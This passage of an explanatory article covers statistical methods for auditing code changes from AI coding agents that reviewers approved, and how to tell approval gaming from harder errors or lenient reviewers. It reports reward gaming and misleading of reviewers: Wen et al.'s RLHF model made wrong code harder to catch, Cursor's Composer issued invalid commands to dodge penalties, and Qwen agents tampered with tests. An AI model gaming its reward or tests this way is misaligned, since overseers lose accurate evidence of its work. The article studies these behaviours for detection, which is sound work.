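| In proportion to group size | 20 | 380 | 0.40 |
| Even split | 200 | 200 | 0.32 |
| Best split | 104 | 296 | 0.29 |

The best split makes each group's sample size proportional to *W* × √(*r*(1 − *r*)). This product is 0.015 for the flagged group and 0.042 for the unflagged one, so about 26% of the audits go to flagged changes and 74% to unflagged ones. With this split, the audit is as precise as a random audit of about 830 changes.

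The gain is limited, although the screen concentrates 50 of the 69 defects in 5% of the changes, because the unflagged group accounts for about three-quarters of the variance (the square of the standard error) even with the best split. An auditor who checked all 500 flagged changes and no others would find 50 defects but have no evidence about the other 19.

A real auditor also doesn't know the defect rates in advance. With the best split, there is a 55% chance that the 296 sampled unflagged changes contain no defects, and the formula would then treat that group's defect rate as zero. By the rule of three, the group's 9,500 changes could still contain up to about 96 defects, and the auditor should report that limit beside the estimate.

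Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, compared ways of using automatic scores when people can label only some of a language model's answers. They recommend starting by grouping answers with similar scores and sampling each group in proportion to its size. Uneven sampling helped more in some datasets, but it could increase the error when the scores were confident despite disagreement in the human labels. Using a first batch of labels to adjust the split reduced the error for 17 of 19 question-answering systems, but the resulting 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

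Their data covered people's preferences and whether evidence supported an answer, not rare defects. In the invented example, proportional sampling barely improves on a random audit. An auditor looking for rare defects therefore has more reason to sample unevenly, but should stay closer to proportional sampling if the screen is untested.

### Correcting for a check that makes mistakes

Weighting does not correct errors in the check. Suppose the auditor runs hidden tests on all 10,000 approved changes. The tests are too weak in some places and too strict in others, so they catch 60% of defective changes but also fail 1% of correct ones. About 41 defective changes and 99 correct ones fail, or 1.41% of the total, and only about 29% of these failures are real defects.

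The Rogan–Gladen formula, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening, works back from the failure rate to the true rate. It uses the check's sensitivity, which is the share of defective changes it fails, and its specificity, which is the share of correct changes it passes. The failure rate is the sum of real catches and false alarms:

failure rate = sensitivity × defect rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − defect rate)

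Solving for the defect rate gives:

defect rate = (failure rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the invented figures, this is (0.01407 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.60 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00407 ÷ 0.59, or 0.69%.

The formula recovers the right answer because the example supplies the exact error rates. A small mistake in the assumed false-alarm rate ruins it:

| Assumed share of correct changes that fail | Estimated defect rate |
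|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.52% |
| 0.8% | 1.03% |
| 1.0% (true value) | 0.69% |
| 1.2% | 0.35% |
| 1.5% | −0.16% |

False alarms account for most of the 1.41%, so a small error in their rate is large compared with what remains after subtracting them. An error in the sensitivity matters less. Assuming 50% or 70% instead of 60% changes the estimate to 0.83% or 0.59%.

Measuring the false-alarm rate precisely enough requires many known-correct changes. If the tests wrongly fail 10 out of 1,000, the 95% interval for that rate runs from 0.48% to 1.83%, which corresponds to defect rates from 1.56% down to below zero. Negative rates also occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a language model to judge whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For the MovieLens film data, specificity was estimated from only three labelled items, and three of the four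 corrected rates were negative.

A confidence interval should therefore include the uncertainty about the check's error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval based on this variance, written here for defects:

variance = [*f*(1 − *f*) ÷ *n* + (1 − *d*)² × *b*(1 − *b*) ÷ *m*₀ + *d*² × *a*(1 − *a*) ÷ *m*₁] ÷ (*a* + *b* − 1)²

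The failure rate is *f*, the defect rate is *d*, and the check has sensitivity *a* and specificity *b*. The check runs on *n* changes, and the auditor measures its error rates on *m*₀ correct and *m*₁ defective ones. With *n* = 10,000, *m*₀ = 1,000 and *m*₁ = 100, the standard error of the estimated defect rate is 0.57 percentage points. A random audit of 400 changes by experts who made no mistakes would have a smaller standard error, 0.41 points.

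Examining every failure by hand removes the false alarms, which solves most of this problem. The formula is then the number of confirmed defects divided by the sensitivity. The 41 confirmed defects (41.4 before rounding) give an estimate of 41.4 ÷ 0.60 = 69. In the earlier example, where tests caught 80% of the defects, 55 confirmed defects give 55 ÷ 0.80, or about 69, which includes the 14 that the tests missed. The same division corrects for experts who prove every defect they report but overlook some.

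The auditor still needs to know the tests' sensitivity. Seeded bugs can be used to estimate it if they are as hard to catch as the real ones. Alternatively, experts can audit a random sample of the changes that passed. The tests then serve as the screen in a two-stage audit, and the auditor does not have to assume any error rate for them.

Uncorrected failure rates also make differences between agents look smaller. Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. The tests in the example switch from overstating to understating at a defect rate of 2.4%. If the true defect rate doubled from 0.69% to 1.38%, the failure rate would rise only from 1.41% to 1.81%.

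Using the same test error rates to correct the results for two agents can be worse than leaving the results uncorrected. Suppose a new version has twice the defect rate of the old one, but its defects are subtler and the tests catch only 30% of them. The tests would fail 1.40% of its approved changes. If the formula still used the old version's sensitivity of 60%, it would estimate a defect rate of 0.68%, and the new version would appear slightly better than the old one.

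Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of reversal in real data when using language models to judge two models' answers to biology questions. One judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a useless one) was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Applying one set of error rates to both models led to a confident conclusion that the less accurate model was better. An auditor should measure the check's error rates separately for each agent version.

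### Why the audit needs some rejected changes

Auditing only approved changes can give the escaped-defect rate but not the miss rate, because the miss rate also depends on how many defective changes reviewers rejected. Medical researchers use the term "verification bias" for the resulting error, which arises when a test result determines which patients receive the more reliable examination.

In the invented example, the true miss rate is 30%, but an auditor couldn't work that out from the 69 approved defects alone. If all 2,000 rejected changes were defective, the miss rate would be 69 ÷ 2,069, or 3.3%. If none were, it would be 100%.

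The remedy is to audit a random sample of rejected changes and weight it the same way. In the section on seeded bugs, 16 of 200 rejected changes were defective, which gave an estimate of 160 among all 2,000. With an estimated 69 defective changes among those approved, the miss rate is 69 ÷ (69 + 160), or 30%. If the 69 comes from the best split of 400 approved changes, the miss rate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Three-quarters of the variance comes from the approved side, so auditing more approved changes would reduce the standard error much more than auditing more rejected ones.

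The same bias can affect measurements of a check's accuracy. If experts examine only the changes a model flags, they can count its false alarms but not the defects it missed.

### Testing a model judge

A language model can screen or judge every approved change at little cost, but even an accurate one produces many false alarms when defects are rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to decide whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism, and measured a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. In the invented example, a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag about 60 of the 69 defective approved changes, along with 318 correct ones.

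To measure a judge's error rates, experts should label a sample of changes without seeing the judge's verdicts. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form displayed the model's answer, which could bias the human labels towards that answer. The human labels may also miss defects. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two people independently labelled 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in nine, with eight in common.

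Judges are most accurate when they have something definite to compare against. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a model judged whether reported findings matched known evidence of a vulnerability. Two security researchers labelled 50 of the findings without seeing the model's answers, and their labels matched its answers on 48. An auditor rarely has such evidence about an ordinary approved change.

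Judging whether a patch is valid is harder. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a model disagreed with the human consensus on 25 patches, and in 22 of those cases it accepted an invalid patch. Only 65% of the patches it accepted were valid. The human raters had initially disagreed on 34 of 115 patches, and those 34 included 14 of the 22 invalid patches the model accepted. Leaving the disputed patches out of the test would therefore have made the model look considerably better.

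Failures to follow the request may be especially hard to judge. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared model judges with the majority verdict of three people on 200 examples of coding agents' behaviour. The models agreed well with the people on questions such as whether an agent had exhausted the computer's resources, but they struggled to tell whether it had followed its instructions, which required tracing its actions through long logs. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) reports that verdicts on code also depend on the choice of model, the task format and the prompt, so an auditor who changes any of these should measure the error rates again.

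The whole system around the judge also needs testing. Zhang and colleagues studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Across 220 test conversations, its model judge flagged a suspected bug in 125, but the automatic gate failed none of them. The gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks, not to the judge's scores. In one batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects while the gate reported none. The Rogan–Gladen formula can't correct this, because an observed failure rate of zero gives an estimate of zero or less. Running a few known defects through the complete system would reveal the fault.

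A judge may also miss the same kinds of defects as the agent that wrote the code. Zietsman points out that when two similar models make the same errors, the second catches few defects that the first missed. A judge's sensitivity on planted bugs can then be a poor estimate of its sensitivity on the agent's own mistakes.

Choosing a judge from another company may reduce this problem, but the two models can still lack the same knowledge. Zietsman argues that any judge without a specification can only compare the code with itself. But shared errors are not inevitable. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge came from the same company as one of the four models it assessed, and its bias was almost the same for that model as for the other three. That task mostly involved matching titles to a catalogue, which leaves less room for a shared misunderstanding than code review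 does.

Shared errors matter less when the model serves only as a screen. Experts still audit some unflagged changes, so the weighted estimate remains unbiased, although the screen saves less work.

### Combining model and expert verdicts

Prediction-powered inference uses a model's verdicts on many changes and corrects them with expert verdicts on a random sample. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the estimator, which for a defect audit is:

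estimate = *M* − (*S* − *E*)

*M* is the share of changes the model flags outside the expert sample, *S* is the share it flags inside the sample, and *E* is the share of the sample that experts find defective. *S* − *E* estimates how far the model's rate is from the true defect rate.

Suppose a model judge has the same error rates as the hidden tests, catching 60% of defective changes and flagging 1% of correct ones. Experts audit 400 random changes and find three defective (0.75%). The judge flagged six of those 400 (1.50%) and 1.41% of the other 9,600. The estimated defect rate is 1.41% − (1.50% − 0.75%), or 0.66%.

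With this method, the auditor does not need to know the judge's sensitivity or specificity, and the estimate is unbiased even if the judge is poor. But a poor judge makes the estimate noisier. If the sample had happened to include ten flagged changes, with the same three defects, the estimate would have been −0.34%.

A refinement called PPI++ reduces this noise by giving the model's verdicts less influence:

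estimate = *E* + λ × (*M* − *S*)

With λ = 0, the auditor ignores the model, and λ = 1 gives the original method. The best value for this judge is about 0.28, which turns the impossible −0.34% into 0.44%. Formulas from Chen and colleagues give these standard errors for the example:

| Method, using the same 400 expert verdicts | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Expert verdicts alone | 0.41 |
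| Rogan–Gladen | 0.93 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 0.57 |
| PPI++, λ = 0.28 | 0.38 |

Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen method in large samples. With defects this rare, however, both are less precise than using the expert verdicts alone. PPI++ is more precise than the expert verdicts alone, but it reduces the number of expert audits needed by only about a sixth. An auditor can't estimate λ reliably from three defects, but can choose it from an earlier audit instead. Chen and colleagues show that the estimate stays unbiased for any λ that does not depend on the new expert verdicts. The usual interval still relies on a normal approximation, so an auditor with only a few defects should also report the exact interval from the experts' sample.

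The Rogan–Gladen method has one advantage over prediction-powered inference, which needs a random sample of the changes under audit. Lee and colleagues show that Rogan–Gladen can use error rates measured on a set with a different share of defects, such as a collection of seeded bugs. This advantage disappears if the check catches seeded bugs more often than the agent's real ones.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that when a model judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, correcting its verdicts can at best halve the number of expert labels needed. This limit applies in the example, because 99.3% of approved changes are correct but the judge is right about only 98.7% of them. The savings measured in the paper's experiments were smaller still.

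*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) combines targeted sampling with prediction-powered inference. Experts check more of the cases where the model is uncertain. The estimate starts with the model's verdict on every case, then adds the experts' corrections, each divided by the probability of checking that case. If every case is equally likely to be checked, this is ordinary prediction-powered inference. In experiments on surveys, census data and proteins, the method needed up to about 80% fewer labels than standard methods.

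*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) instead divides the cases into groups and chooses a separate λ for each. The extra correction may add little, because the grouping already captures much of the information in the model's scores. After Liu and colleagues divided their data into ten score groups, the best correction they tested reduced the mean squared error by only a further 1% to 5%. So a weighted average of expert verdicts is a sensible starting point.

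*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) used prediction-powered inference to compare versions of the open-source coding agent OpenHands, though it measured user satisfaction instead of correctness. Users rated only about 5% of the more than 36,000 sessions, so the researchers trained a model to predict the missing ratings from signs such as the user's messages and whether the agent had uploaded its code near the end. Combining the predictions with the real ratings made the confidence intervals nearly 40% narrower than those from the ratings alone.

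Users chose whether to leave a rating, so the rated sessions were not a random sample. They contained more user messages than the unrated ones, although most other differences between the two groups were small. Satisfaction is also closer to approval than to correctness, since a user can be pleased with code before its defects appear. To estimate escaped defects with this method, an auditor would have to replace the ratings with expert verdicts on randomly chosen changes.

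## Telling approval gaming from harder errors and more lenient reviewers

Even an accurate miss rate does not show why reviewers approve wrong work. In another invented example, a team replaces its coding agent with a new version. Both versions get 50% of their tasks right, and reviewers approve 90% of the correct work from each. But the share of wrong work that reviewers approve rises from 30% with the old version to 60% with the new one.

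Overall approval rises from 60% (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30) to 75% (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.60), but the escaped-defect rate also rises, from 25% (15 of every 60 approved changes) to 40% (30 of every 75). A team that tracks only approvals would mistakenly think the new version is much better.

The agent may have learned to make wrong work convincing, which would be approval gaming. It may instead have stopped making obvious mistakes, so the remaining ones are harder to see. Or the reviewers may have become more lenient, for instance because they are busier or trust the agent more. The right response depends on the cause. Gaming calls for a different training reward, harder errors call for better tests and review tools, and busy or overly trusting reviewers need a lighter load or a second reader.

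### How harder errors and changed reviewers affect the rates

Suppose that each version attempts 1,200 tasks, and that reviewers approve 10% of easy-to-spot errors and 70% of hard-to-spot ones, whichever version made them.

| Invented example | Easy errors | Hard errors | Wrong work approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 400 | 200 | 180 of 600 (30%) |
| New version, equally accurate | 100 | 500 | 360 of 600 (60%) |
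| New version, more accurate | 100 | 200 | 150 of 300 (50%) |

The equally accurate version shows exactly the same suspicious pattern, even though reviewers spot each kind of error as well as before. This can happen when an agent fixes an obvious fault but leaves a subtle one. For example, a billing script that used to crash might now run but give a few customers the wrong total.

The more accurate version corrects 300 of the easy errors and changes nothing else. The miss rate still rises from 30% to 50%, because most of the remaining errors are the hard ones. But reviewers approve fewer defective changes (150 instead of 180), and the escaped-defect rate falls from 25% to about 16%. The miss rate can therefore rise because the agent has improved.

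If the reviewers had changed, their approval rate for correct work would often have changed too. In a standard model of such judgements, a reviewer forms an impression of each code change and approves it if the impression is good enough. Suppose impressions of correct and wrong work follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width. A reviewer who lowers the bar enough to raise approval of wrong work from 30% to 60% will then also raise approval of correct work from 90% to 98%. In the example, approval of correct work stayed at 90%, so a lower bar alone does not fit the results. Reviewers who read less carefully could still produce this pattern, because they would find it harder to tell correct work from wrong work.

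### A comparison that separates the causes

To find out whether the reviewers have changed, the auditor runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and shows the results to the same group of reviewers in the same period. Reviewers must not know which version wrote a change, and they must see the changes in random order so that practice and fatigue affect both versions equally. No reviewer should see the same task twice, since working through a problem once makes its errors easier to find. For each task, half the reviewers can judge the old version's attempt and the other half the new version's.

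Experts or hidden tests determine which attempts are wrong, but the team's usual reviewers must review them, with their usual tools and time. These reviewers should also see the agent's description of its work, because the test is partly of whether a persuasive description affects approval. Experts who re-review the code don't see the description, so that it can't bias their verdict.

If reviewers still approve the new version's wrong work more often under these conditions, the work itself has changed. The auditor then needs a comparison agent to tell gaming from harder errors. This agent starts from the same model and trains on the same tasks for as long, but it is rewarded for correctness instead of approval. If the new version makes fewer easy mistakes only because it got better at programming, reviewers should miss the comparison agent's errors just as often.

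| Main cause | New version compared with old | Approval-trained agent compared with correctness-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Changed reviewers | Same miss rate | Same miss rate |
| Harder errors from ordinary improvement | Higher for the new version | Same miss rate |
| Approval gaming | Higher for the new version | Higher for the approval-trained agent |

All three causes can operate at once. Suppose that in the blind comparison, reviewers approve 35% of the old version's wrong work, 50% of the comparison agent's and 60% of the new version's. Of the original rise from 30% to 60%, five points would then come from more lenient reviewers, 15 from harder errors and ten from training on approval. This division assumes that people review in the experiment as they do in daily work. Detecting a jump from 30% to 60% takes about 40 defective changes per version, but distinguishing 50% from 60% takes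 nearly 400.

The two trained agents should be equally accurate, because a more accurate agent tends to be left with harder errors. If the correctness-trained agent becomes more accurate, the auditor can use an earlier saved version of it or compare only the tasks that both agents got wrong. To match the types of error as well, someone who has not seen the reviewers' verdicts sorts the errors into types, such as crashes, boundary errors and missing requirements. The auditor then calculates a miss rate for each type and averages the rates using the same mix of types for both agents. In the table of easy and hard errors, applying the old version's mix to the equally accurate new version gives a miss rate of ⅔ × 10% + ⅓ × 70% = 30%, so the apparent rise disappears.

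Matching by type can also hide gaming. An agent rewarded for approval might learn to remove only the faults that reviewers look for. Its remaining errors would then be of types that are harder to catch because of the reward, and matching would remove the effect the auditor wants to measure. The auditor should report both the unmatched and the matched difference. The unmatched difference estimates the whole effect of training on approval, and the matched one shows how much of that effect comes from something other than error type, such as presentation.

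The correctness reward will itself be imperfect. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined training runs on SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks with tests. The model learned by comparing several attempts at the same task. Tasks whose tests were judged to reject correct fixes supplied 19.5% of the groups of attempts it could learn from (12.2% by a stricter count). A comparison agent trained on such tests learns partly from wrong labels, so the auditor should check the agent's accuracy with different tests.

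A team that buys its agent usually can't train a comparison agent, but it can still have reviewers compare versions without knowing which is which. It can test presentation separately by showing some reviewers a defective change with the agent's own description and others the same change with a plain one. If the agent's description raises the miss rate more for the new version than for the old, the new version has become more persuasive. To detect changes in the reviewers over time, the team can keep a stock of old changes with known verdicts and slip a few that reviewers haven't seen into review every month, as in a seeded-bug audit.

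A team using an AI reviewer can hold it constant by freezing its model, instructions and settings, including how much reasoning it does. The effect of extra reasoning is hard to predict, since *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) cites evidence that it differs between model families. Freezing the reviewer rules out increased leniency as a cause. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) explains that a judge with a fixed bias only shifts scores by a constant, so the bias cannot make scores rise while true quality falls.

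*Rubric Dropout* also describes a way to monitor gaming during training. Every 20 training steps, the judge that supplied the reward and a stronger judge from another model family graded the model's answers to unfamiliar questions. The share of criteria that the training judge accepted and the stronger judge rejected measured how far their grades had diverged. The stronger judge can be wrong too, so a team that uses this method for code should also run hidden tests.

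### The experiment by Wen and colleagues

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of whether training for approval makes errors harder to catch. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a model on a reward that imitates people's ratings. The study used programming problems from the APPS benchmark and questions about long texts. APPS problems have an average of 34 tests each, and the researchers counted a program as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

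They had too few human ratings of programs to train a model of the reviewers. In a pilot study, people typically checked a program by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers instead rewarded a small code model, Deepseek-Coder-7B, whenever its program passed the two easiest APPS tests for the problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, compared with 0.63 between two people's verdicts and 0.49 between actual correctness and human verdicts.

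Ten students with Python experience then judged programs that the model had written for 250 problems before and after this training. They had ten minutes per program, could run it on their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts. They did not know which version of the model had written a program, and no one judged the same problem twice.

| Programming results | Before training | After training |
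|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts by reviewers | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approvals rose by 14.3 percentage points, but correctness did not improve. False approvals rose by 18.3 points on problems that both versions got wrong, so a different choice of problems does not explain the rise. After training, reviewers were wrong almost half the time.

A change of reviewers can't explain this result, because the same people judged both versions blind. They also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for nine of the ten reviewers, but with so few people the evidence is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

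Harder errors explain part of the gap between approval and correctness. Reviewers often began by looking for code that might crash on unusual input. In one problem, a cinema clerk has to give change to a queue of customers. The original model's program looked up the two previous customers even when there were none, and a reviewer spotted this at once. The trained model's program avoided that mistake and passed all five of the reviewer's tests, but was still wrong.

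The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Reviewers who couldn't follow the code relied on a few simple tests, which the model had learned to pass. In one case, the trained model's program passed all the reviewer's tests but only 26.8% of the APPS tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the APPS tests but failed the first test the reviewer tried.

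Wen and colleagues also trained a comparison model on the full set of tests, so that only correct programs earned a reward. People judged its answers to 160 of the 250 questions in each task. Correctness rose, and false approvals increased much less than with the flawed reward. On programming, reviewers became better at knowing when they were right. This is evidence that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the rise in false approvals.

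However, the comparison model was not matched for accuracy or type of error, so the study does not show how much of the remaining difference came from unreadable code and how much from the removal of easily spotted faults. Both would count as approval gaming if the reward produced them, but they call for different defences, since a rule about readable code would help with the first and stronger tests with the second.

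The programming experiment also rewarded the model for passing weak tests, not for winning human approval, and the reviewers happened to rely on weak tests too. Real pull request reviewers know the project, read descriptions and can ask for changes, so a model trained on their approvals might learn quite different habits.

### What the critique found

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the study's code and concluded that errors in the set-up had probably inflated its results. Their main objections concern the questions about long texts. The training program cut each text so short that in 86% to 89% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer, and the reward model, which scored the answers, did not see the text at all. Training could therefore make the model's answers more convincing, but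 could hardly teach it to answer correctly.

Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full text, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it stayed at about 50%.

Their results do not support their claim that the missing text alone caused the original reward hacking. When they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy fell to little better than guessing, but the reward hacking did not return. The newer model or the new instructions must therefore have contributed to its disappearance. They also tested only one of the two reward models for this task, and they did not repeat the human study.

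The critique weakens the programming result much less. The training program cut off the problem description in about a third of cases and limited answers to 384 tokens (short pieces of text). The length limit could have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, one of the ways the trained model misled reviewers. The model could also have written more complicated code to cover cases it could not see in the shortened descriptions. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model, but they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

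The comparison model probably trained under the same limits, but it still became more accurate and misled reviewers much less. If it did train under them, the limits alone would not explain the 18.3-point rise well. A rerun with full problem descriptions and longer answers would settle whether the limits caused the rise.

The original researchers replied that they had deliberately designed the flawed rewards to imitate judges with little time or information. They had not told the model to deceive anyone or rewarded deception directly, and they said that cutting off long inputs is common in training software. They make a fair case that nobody intended the model to mislead people, but a less convincing one that the set-up was typical, since the paper had called its training standard and never mentioned that inputs were cut off.

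Neither side disputes that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The programming experiment is still reasonable evidence that a reward based on shallow checks can make wrong code harder to catch, but its figures should not serve as estimates for a modern agent trained on real approvals.

### Do reviewers become less careful with agent code?

Evidence about changing reviewers comes mainly from public projects. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in the AIDev data. Together they submitted 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025. The researchers put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths. Approvals made up 27.9% of reviews in the earliest tenth and 42.4% in the latest, a rise of 14.5 percentage points. (The rates are low because many reviews only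 leave comments.)

The 14.5-point figure is the difference between the two ends of the trend. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, approval rose by only 6.7 points, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change.

Over the same months, approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything. Their comments on agent code also fell, from 1.01 per review to 0.79. *Habituation at the Gate* interprets the combination as habituation, in which reviewers check less closely after many uneventful approvals.

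None of this shows that the approved code became less correct. The study did not measure correctness, as the researchers acknowledge, and all four main agents received updates in 2025. If the agents improved, careful reviewers should have approved more of their work and found less to comment on.

If reviewers always approve the same share of correct work and the same share of wrong work, the rise in approval equals the rise in correctness times the difference between those two shares. That difference cannot exceed 100 percentage points, so correctness would have to have risen by at least 14.5 points to explain the whole trend. That is a large improvement for seven months, though not implausible for coding agents at that time.

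The researchers argue against this explanation because approval rose with each reviewer's experience and hardly at all with the calendar date. But experience and date rise together for any one reviewer, and some reviewers had only ten reviews, so the data can barely separate the two. Experience could also improve the code itself. The developer who gives an agent a task often reviews the result, and may learn with practice which tasks the agent handles well and how to describe them. Approval would then rise with experience even if neither the agent nor the reviewer's standards changed.

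The fall in comments is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people usually comment when they want something changed. Suppose approving reviews contain no line-by-line comments and all other reviews average 1.4, both early and late. The shift towards approval alone would then reduce the average from 1.01 to 0.81, nearly the whole observed fall. If approving reviews averaged 0.3 comments, the shift would still account for about two-thirds of the fall. Reviewers could therefore have inspected every change as closely as before.

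Comparisons between agents do not settle the question either. Among people who reviewed more than one agent, approval rose by about nine or ten points for each of Codex, Copilot and Devin. A change in the reviewers could explain this, but so could an improvement in all three agents. In separate analyses of each agent across all its repeat reviewers, only Copilot's rise was clearly different from zero.

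The human-written pull requests rule out general leniency but are not a perfect control. Projects may have assigned routine work to agents and difficult changes to people, which would lower approval of human code and raise approval of agent code. The human figures also describe reviewers as a group, because too few reviewers had reviewed enough of both kinds of code to compare how each one treated them.

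The wait before a review doesn't clearly show whether reviewers became more lenient. The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. The researchers suspect longer queues, but the records don't show how long anyone spent reading. At the company that told its engineers to double their output, approvals without a comment stayed at about half of all pull requests, so comment counts don't follow the same trend everywhere.

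Habituation is a plausible explanation and would fit the laboratory findings on rare targets, but a mixture of better agents, better-chosen tasks and less careful reviewers explains the data about equally well. Experts could test this directly with the existing data by re-reviewing random samples of early and late approved changes without knowing the dates. Habituation would be much more likely if the late changes contained more defects, or if reviewers had missed a larger share of equally difficult defects in them. In the meantime, the study's advice to rotate reviewers and give long runs of approvals a second look takes little effort and does not depend on the cause.

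### Looking for habituation in review comments

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up from September 2026, examined whether reviewers' language reveals habituation. It analysed 10,104 comments by the same group of reviewers, measuring the variety of the vocabulary, how predictable the words were, and how often comments referred to specific code or suggested an action. None of these four measures declined as reviewers gained experience. The average comment length also stayed almost the same, at 17.6 words at the start and 17.5 at the end.

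Reviewers thus wrote fewer comments, but the comments were as detailed as before. One would expect this if reviewers took the same care and found fewer problems, but it could also happen if they looked at less of the code.

The researchers then used a language model to represent each comment's meaning as a list of numbers. These numbers differed more between a reviewer's earlier and later comments than between two random halves of the same reviewer's comments. A classifier used the numbers to predict whether five consecutive comments came from the later half of a reviewer's comments. Its F1 score was 0.74, compared with 0.71 for always predicting "later". F1 combines the share of later groups found with the share of "later" predictions that were correct. The classifier was right 66% of the time, compared with 55% for always predicting "later".

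*Beyond Lexical Metrics* calls this a usable habituation classifier, which is too generous because it only predicts whether comments came later. A reviewer's comments can also change because the project has moved on to a different feature, and the mix of topics in the comments did shift over time. Nobody has shown that reviewers whose comments change more also miss more defects, and the researchers had no defect data to test this.

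The comments would also be a poor early warning. Changes in approval rates helped predict later changes in how often comments referred to specific code, but there was little sign of the reverse. A team that waited for the comments to change would probably notice the change in approvals first. It could measure directly whether reviewers are missing more errors by giving them planted bugs or old changes with known verdicts.

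### Training coding agents on approval since 2024

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a coding agent on human review feedback and then measured both human approval and correctness, though several projects come close.

The company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a training cycle that can produce a new version every five hours. In a test against the previous model, users kept 2.28% more of the agent's edits and sent 3.13% fewer messages expressing dissatisfaction.

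The model also found ways to avoid bad ratings. The training program initially discarded attempts that contained an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. The engineers noticed that it was editing less and less and changed the reward.

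Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder when the judges are real users trying to get work done. This is true of failures that users notice, but a user who overlooks a defect will keep the edit and send no complaint, so both user measures would improve if Composer got better at hiding its mistakes. The engineers run coding tests before each release to catch serious regressions, but they do not report correctness with the user measures. Their two examples are good evidence that a deployed agent can learn to exploit a feedback system, though neither involved making wrong code look right.

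Training on user feedback can also make an agent more capable. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) used feedback from people working with its coding agents as one of several rewards and reported gains on five internal benchmarks, including 13.3 points on one. These results do not show whether users became more likely to accept the remaining errors, because an agent can improve on average and still become more misleading when it is wrong.

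*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) uses part of the right design but has no human reviewers. It compares three versions of a small Qwen model: the original, one rewarded for passing tests, and one rewarded for an AI judge's approval. When the researchers ran the models a second time, both trained versions wrote code with invalid syntax more than 60% of the time, up from less than 1%, but the original didn't get worse. Running the code clearly distinguished the damaged judge-trained model from the original, but scores from AI judges barely changed.

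The damage is not evidence of approval gaming, because it affected the test-trained model almost as badly (63% compared with 67%). Without that model for comparison, someone might easily have blamed the judge's reward. The researchers could not confirm that the model files and settings were the same in both runs, because their records were incomplete. A team making such a comparison should therefore save the exact model files and settings, and run a syntax check before having any judge evaluate the code.

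Logs of agent behaviour may be another source of evidence for teams that cannot run the full comparison. In its work on test rewards, the Qwen Team logged what its agents did during training and checked which behaviours were associated with passing the tests. Agents passed on about 60% of attempts overall, 72% of those where they had looked up an existing solution, and 47% of those where they had tampered with the tests. After the team added monitoring and better task filtering, the share of benchmark tasks solved by such shortcuts fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, while the share solved without them rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. If the two shares add up to the total, the headline score fell from about 69% to 61% even though the agent solved more tasks legitimately.

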